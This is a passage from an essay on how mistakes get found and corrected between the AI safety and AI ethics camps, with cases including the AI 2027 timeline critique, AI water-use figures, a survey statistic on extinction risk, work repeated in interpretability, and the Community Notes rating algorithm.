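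4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + … = 4.5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

The time horizon becomes infinite in less than four years, whatever its starting value. When a Reddit user changed that value from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the simulation's median date for a superhuman coder moved to 2035, but its most likely date was still mid-2026.

titotal also ran the model backwards. It implied that AI research was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, whereas one of the team's forecasters had put the speed-up from AI assistance at 3% to 30%. And a graph that the team had shared as its prediction had not come from the model at all.

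Eli Lifland, who had checked a draft of the critique for factual errors, replied within five hours of its publication. He agreed that the graph was unrepresentative, dropped one of the arguments for the curve, and awarded titotal $500 for finding mistakes. He still thought a superhuman coder by 2027 was a serious possibility. At first he wrote that the criticisms would not move the team's median forecast much, but later edited his comment to say that they might. The team eventually calculated that fixing the one bug titotal had found would delay the median by about nine months. titotal, in turn, apologised for accusing the team of a falsehood about one parameter after learning that he had overlooked a table.

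Some of the camp's members minded the tone. In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, Zvi was thankful for the substance but wished titotal had left the word "bad" out of the title.

AI Futures Project replaced the whole model in December 2025, eight months after publishing *AI 2027*. *AI Futures Model* (2025) puts the superhuman coder about five years later than the old model did when both use median settings and an accelerating curve. The project attributes about two of those years to a smaller boost from AI systems that help with AI research. The old model had ignored that further improvements get harder to find, and it had a bug in how it estimated the boost. The project attributes about a year each to new parameter values, slower growth in computing power and staff, and the computing power that experiments need. The team found much of this itself. It kept an accelerating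 curve, so it did not accept titotal's main objection.

The critique showed that the model was poor, but it did not show that the forecast was too early. titotal drew six curves that each arguably fit the data and endorsed none of them. Their dates for a superhuman coder ranged from less than a year away to never. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo then moved his median for a similar milestone forward again, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

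The correction reached the forums at once but the wider public late and in distorted form. Almost a million people had visited the scenario's website within weeks, and a video about it drew millions of views. Few of those people are likely to have read a long technical post on the EA Forum. Several newspapers covered the new model around the turn of the year, but AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) says they misreported it. The Guardian and the Daily Mirror, for example, implied that the team had been confident about 2027. They also compared the most likely year in the old forecast with the median in the new one. This exaggerated the change, because forecasts of this kind have a long tail of late dates, which usually puts the median after the most likely year. Kokotajlo's median for human-level AI had moved from 2028 to the end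 of 2030. The project has since added a paragraph about its uncertainty to the scenario's foreword.

### Why these cases give no rate

Both critics doubted the conclusion before they checked the numbers. Masley had spent months questioning claims about AI's water use, and titotal had expected the forecast to fail. Sympathetic readers had less reason to check. Hundreds of people reviewed *AI 2027* before it came out, but a team member later recalled that almost none had looked at the timeline model. These cases fit the idea that a camp needs dissenters or opponents to find its mistakes, but two cases are far too few to establish it.

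These two cases also cannot show how often errors get corrected, because nobody can count the errors that went unnoticed. Both involved unusually cooperative people and claims that anyone could test with a calculator or a copy of the code. An error of judgement, such as ignoring a kind of harm, would be much harder to prove.

A researcher could estimate a rate by drawing a random sample of claims from each camp's most-read works and giving the same sample to two checkers from different camps. Suppose one checker finds 10 errors, the other finds 8, and 4 errors appear on both lists. The second checker found 4 of the first one's 10 errors, or 40%. If she finds 40% of all errors, her 8 imply a total of about 20:

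10 × 8 ÷ 4 = 20

The two lists contain 14 different errors, so about six would remain undiscovered. The true number could be higher, because both checkers will tend to find the errors that are easier to spot. The researcher could then see how many of the 20 had already been corrected in public.

### A bottle of water for every query

Critics of AI often say that a chatbot uses a bottle of water to answer a question. Bateman and Masley were still warning readers in *Is AI as Bad for the Environment as Everyone Thinks?* (July 2026) that the statistic might prove wrong when checked.

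The claim goes back to the Riverside study that Hao used. In 2023, its researchers estimated that GPT-3 consumed a half-litre bottle of water for every 10 to 50 medium-length responses, depending on where and when it ran. That is 10 to 50 millilitres per response, including water that power stations evaporate while generating the electricity. In 2024, the Washington Post worked with one of the researchers and published a figure of 519 millilitres for a 100-word email written by GPT-4.

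Most figures that companies published in 2025 are far lower. Google reported 0.26 millilitres of water for the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave about 0.32 millilitres for an average ChatGPT query. The French company Mistral, which used a broader life-cycle method, reported 45 millilitres for a response of about a page.

The newspaper's figure is about 2,000 times Google's, and most of the gap comes from electricity. The Post assumed 140 watt-hours per email, while Google measured 0.24 per prompt:

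electricity per answer: 140 ÷ 0.24 ≈ 583 times

water per watt-hour: 3.7 ÷ 1.1 ≈ 3.4 times

The smaller factor partly reflects what each figure includes. Google counted the water that cools its data centres but left out the water used to generate their electricity, and one of the Riverside researchers criticised the company for this. Including that water might triple or quadruple Google's number, but it would still be around a millilitre.

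A bottle of water per query is therefore a bad estimate for an ordinary question to a current chatbot. The researchers had to infer the energy use of systems whose owners disclosed very little, so the figure was never a measurement. The companies' figures are weak too, because Altman did not explain his, and a figure for the median text prompt is a poor guide to what agents use when they work for hours. A region's water supply also depends on the total that data centres draw, which can grow while the amount per query falls.

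The bottle comparison probably persisted because people can picture it and it supports a worry they already have. As people repeated the claim, they dropped the original range of 10 to 50 responses, which was less memorable. A reader who has heard the claim many times may never come across Google's technical report, and one who distrusts technology companies has some reason to discount it.

### Half of AI researchers and a 10% chance of extinction

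AI safety also has a long-lived statistic, that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance that AI will wipe out humanity. Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin of the Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns about the harms of technology, made it famous in a March 2023 talk. Within weeks, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who later argued in the Munk Debate against the claim that AI poses an existential threat, challenged the statistic on her blog.

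In 2022, AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, surveyed people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and about 17% of them replied. One question asked for the probability that human inability to control advanced AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 10%, so half the answers were 10% or higher. But only about 160 people received and answered that question, so that half is about 80 people.

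The slogan also leaves out disempowerment, which some respondents may have thought likelier than extinction. The wording of the question also mattered. The same survey asked other participants about extinction or disempowerment from AI in general, without mentioning control, and their median answer was 5%. That answer should have been at least as high as the answer to the question about control, because loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause such an outcome. Many respondents probably had no settled number in mind.

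A larger survey by the same group in late 2023 had 2,778 participants. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. Better data therefore supported something close to the original claim, although only about 15% of the people invited took part. Nobody knows how the rest would have answered. People who worry about AI may be more willing to fill in a long questionnaire about its future, or less willing to help a group they consider biased.

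Of the two surviving claims, the bottle-of-water figure is further off, too high by a factor of hundreds or more for a typical query. The survey claim is roughly right about the people who answered one version of the question, but misleading when someone presents it as what half of all AI researchers think about extinction. In both cases, the public version lost the details a listener would need to judge it. Numbers from different surveys also get mixed up in academic work. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites the researchers' median as 5%, from an older survey that had asked about the long-run effects of human-level AI.

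### Whether talk of catastrophe distracts from present harm

Many people in AI ethics argue that warnings about extinction draw attention away from the harm AI does now. The sociologist Alex Hanna and Emily Bender made this case in Scientific American in 2023, as did a Nature editorial that year. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, were mainly interested in this claim and tested one version of it in three online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain.

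Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. All participants then rated various risks. If warnings of catastrophe distract people from present harms, those who read the warnings should rate these harms lower than the control group does.

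The catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. The best evidence that they distracted people from present harms came from the second experiment, where readers of those headlines rated the impact of such harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result just missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests. In the third and largest experiment, their ratings were 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe.

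The experiments are good evidence that reading a few alarming headlines does not make people stop caring about bias or lost jobs, but weaker evidence about distraction in general. Participants answered soon after a single exposure, and most had presumably read about AI before. They could also rate every risk highly, because giving one risk a high rating did not require giving another a lower one. Attention and money are limited, so a better test would make people choose, for example by dividing a fixed budget between the two kinds of risk. Hoes and Gilardi did ask some participants to rank the risks, but their short paper bases its conclusion on the ratings.

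The title of Hoes's paper is broader than its result. Hoes is more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, concluding that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of present ones. Some people in AI safety nevertheless treated the paper as a complete refutation of the claim that such discussion distracts from present risks.

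Hanna, Bender and the other well-known proponents do not appear to have replied to the experiments. They could reasonably answer that they were talking about institutions, where different risks compete for space in a minister's one AI bill or a foundation's one budget, whatever the public thinks. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) counts the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open whether warnings of catastrophe affect funding, regulation and the choice of experts. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas make documented harms less visible.

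The institutional version of the claim also needs evidence of cause and effect. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the argument into steps and examines whether each supposed effect happens, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it takes attention from present harms. For instance, investment in AI rose along with talk of extinction, but the release of ChatGPT could explain both. Researchers could test the claim by following legislatures and foundations over several years to see whether work on present harms shrank, or grew more slowly, where interest in catastrophe rose most. Nobody seems to have done this, so the institutional version remains untested, although the public version has failed its test.

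### Work repeated in interpretability

Separation can also waste effort even when no one makes an error. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes two communities that try to explain what happens inside language models. The older one grew out of natural language processing, the academic study of language software, and has had its own workshop, BlackboxNLP, since 2018. The newer one, which calls its work "mechanistic interpretability", formed largely around AI safety and published much of its early work in blog posts and on company websites.

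Saphra and Wiegreffe, who come from the older community, found four meanings of "mechanistic". In the strictest technical sense, it means research that shows which internal parts of a model cause a behaviour. More loosely, it covers any study of a model's internals. It can also be a cultural label for the newer community. Many researchers from the older community have adopted the term too, so it can also refer to the whole field. A paper could therefore count as mechanistic because of who wrote it, even if an older paper with similar methods did not.

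Changes in terminology make earlier work hard to find. A newcomer who searches for "mechanistic interpretability" will miss papers from before the term became common, and may spend months on a problem already solved. Researchers in the older community have complained that the newer one repeated their work.

Camps can easily miss each other's work when they use different names for similar methods. In one widely used technique, a researcher runs a model on two slightly different sentences, copies an internal value from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes. If it does, that part of the model probably matters. Jesse Vig and colleagues used interventions of this kind in 2020 to trace gender bias in GPT-2, calling their approach causal mediation analysis. Safety researchers later popularized a similar technique as "activation patching". Someone who knew only the second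 name might not learn that an early use of the method addressed bias, a central concern of AI ethics.

Repeated work can be useful, because a second group that reaches the same result independently has in effect replicated it. But replication helps only if someone notices that the results match, and different vocabularies make that less likely. Nobody has counted how many mechanistic papers repeat older findings, so it is unknown how much effort is wasted. An experienced researcher could check a random sample of these papers against the earlier literature.

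Although some people on both sides were irritated, the case looks more like an epistemic bubble than an echo chamber. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn of similar rediscovery between AI safety and AI ethics. Papers like *Mechanistic?* can reduce such rediscovery by showing each group what the other calls the same idea.

### How Community Notes looks for agreement

Masley and titotal each persuaded the people who had made the mistake. On social media, a correction usually has to persuade strangers, and deciding on corrections by majority vote would let the larger camp correct the smaller one. Community Notes, which Twitter launched in 2021 as Birdwatch, is designed to avoid this. Volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. A note appears publicly only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

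Stefan Wojcik and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, explain how the system identifies such notes. A rating is 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful. The program predicts each rating from four parts:

predicted rating = average + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater viewpoint × note viewpoint)

The average covers all ratings. The rater intercept is high for someone who approves of most notes. The viewpoint numbers capture taste, so the last term is positive when a note suits a rater's side and negative when it does not. The note intercept is the remaining approval, which viewpoint can't explain. The program estimates all these numbers from the ratings, so raters don't have to state their politics. It publishes a note if the note's intercept reaches about 0.40.

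Suppose someone on X repeats the claim that a data centre would use a thousand times as much water as Cerrillos. Ada dislikes AI and has a viewpoint of −1, while Ben likes it and has a viewpoint of +1. Both have a rater intercept of 0, and the average is 0.4. One note says that worries about AI and water are hysteria. Another explains the mistaken unit and links to Hao's correction.

| Note | Ada's rating | Ben's rating | Note viewpoint | Note intercept |
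|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Worries about water are hysteria" | 0 | 1 | +0.5 | 0.1 |
| "The source confused litres and cubic metres" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |

For the first note, the formula gives 0.4 + 0 + 0.1 − 0.5 = 0 for Ada and 0.4 + 0 + 0.1 + 0.5 = 1 for Ben. The intercept is only 0.1, so the note stays hidden. If 90 people like Ben and 10 like Ada rated it, 90% would call it helpful, but its intercept would still be 0.1 because viewpoint explains the whole difference between their ratings. The second note passes. In practice, the program pulls every number towards zero, and the intercepts most strongly, so a note needs more than two ratings. X has since added rules to this basic model.

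Posts spread less once a note appears on them. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Isaac Slaughter and colleagues, 2025) compared posts that received a note with similar posts that did not. After a note appeared, reposts fell by about 46% and views by about 14%. Over a post's whole life, reposts fell by only about 11% and views by about 6%, because most people had seen the post before the note arrived. Yuwei Chuai and colleagues (2024) found no clear fall in engagement with misleading posts when Twitter introduced the system more widely, and also thought the notes came too late. These figures don't measure whether readers changed their minds.

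People on opposing sides do much of the checking. Jennifer Allen, Cameron Martel and David Rand (2022) found in *Birds of a Feather Don't Fact-Check Each Other* that early users of Birdwatch, Twitter's crowdsourced fact-checking program, were more likely to criticise posts by people from the other party and to rate those people's notes as unhelpful. Their criticism finds errors, but their ratings also block corrections, so the system has to look for agreement between the two sides.

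When no agreement forms, the note stays hidden from ordinary users and the post stays uncorrected, even if the note is accurate. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had sued, examined 283 misleading posts about the 2024 US election for which volunteers had proposed accurate notes. It reported that 209 of the posts (74%) displayed no note. The group chose the posts and judged the notes itself, so the percentage may not apply to all posts. But because notes need agreement to appear, the system works worst on the most divisive subjects.

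Another difficulty with AI disputes is that the basic model gives each rater a single viewpoint number, which reflects whichever division best explains ratings in general, probably party politics. Views on AI risk only partly follow party lines. If AI enthusiasts on the left and right all liked a note that mocked AI ethics, the program could count their approval as agreement between opponents. This is more likely on X if AI's critics have moved to Bluesky and no longer rate notes on X. A version for AI risk would have to estimate viewpoints only from ratings of notes about AI, and it would need raters from every camp.
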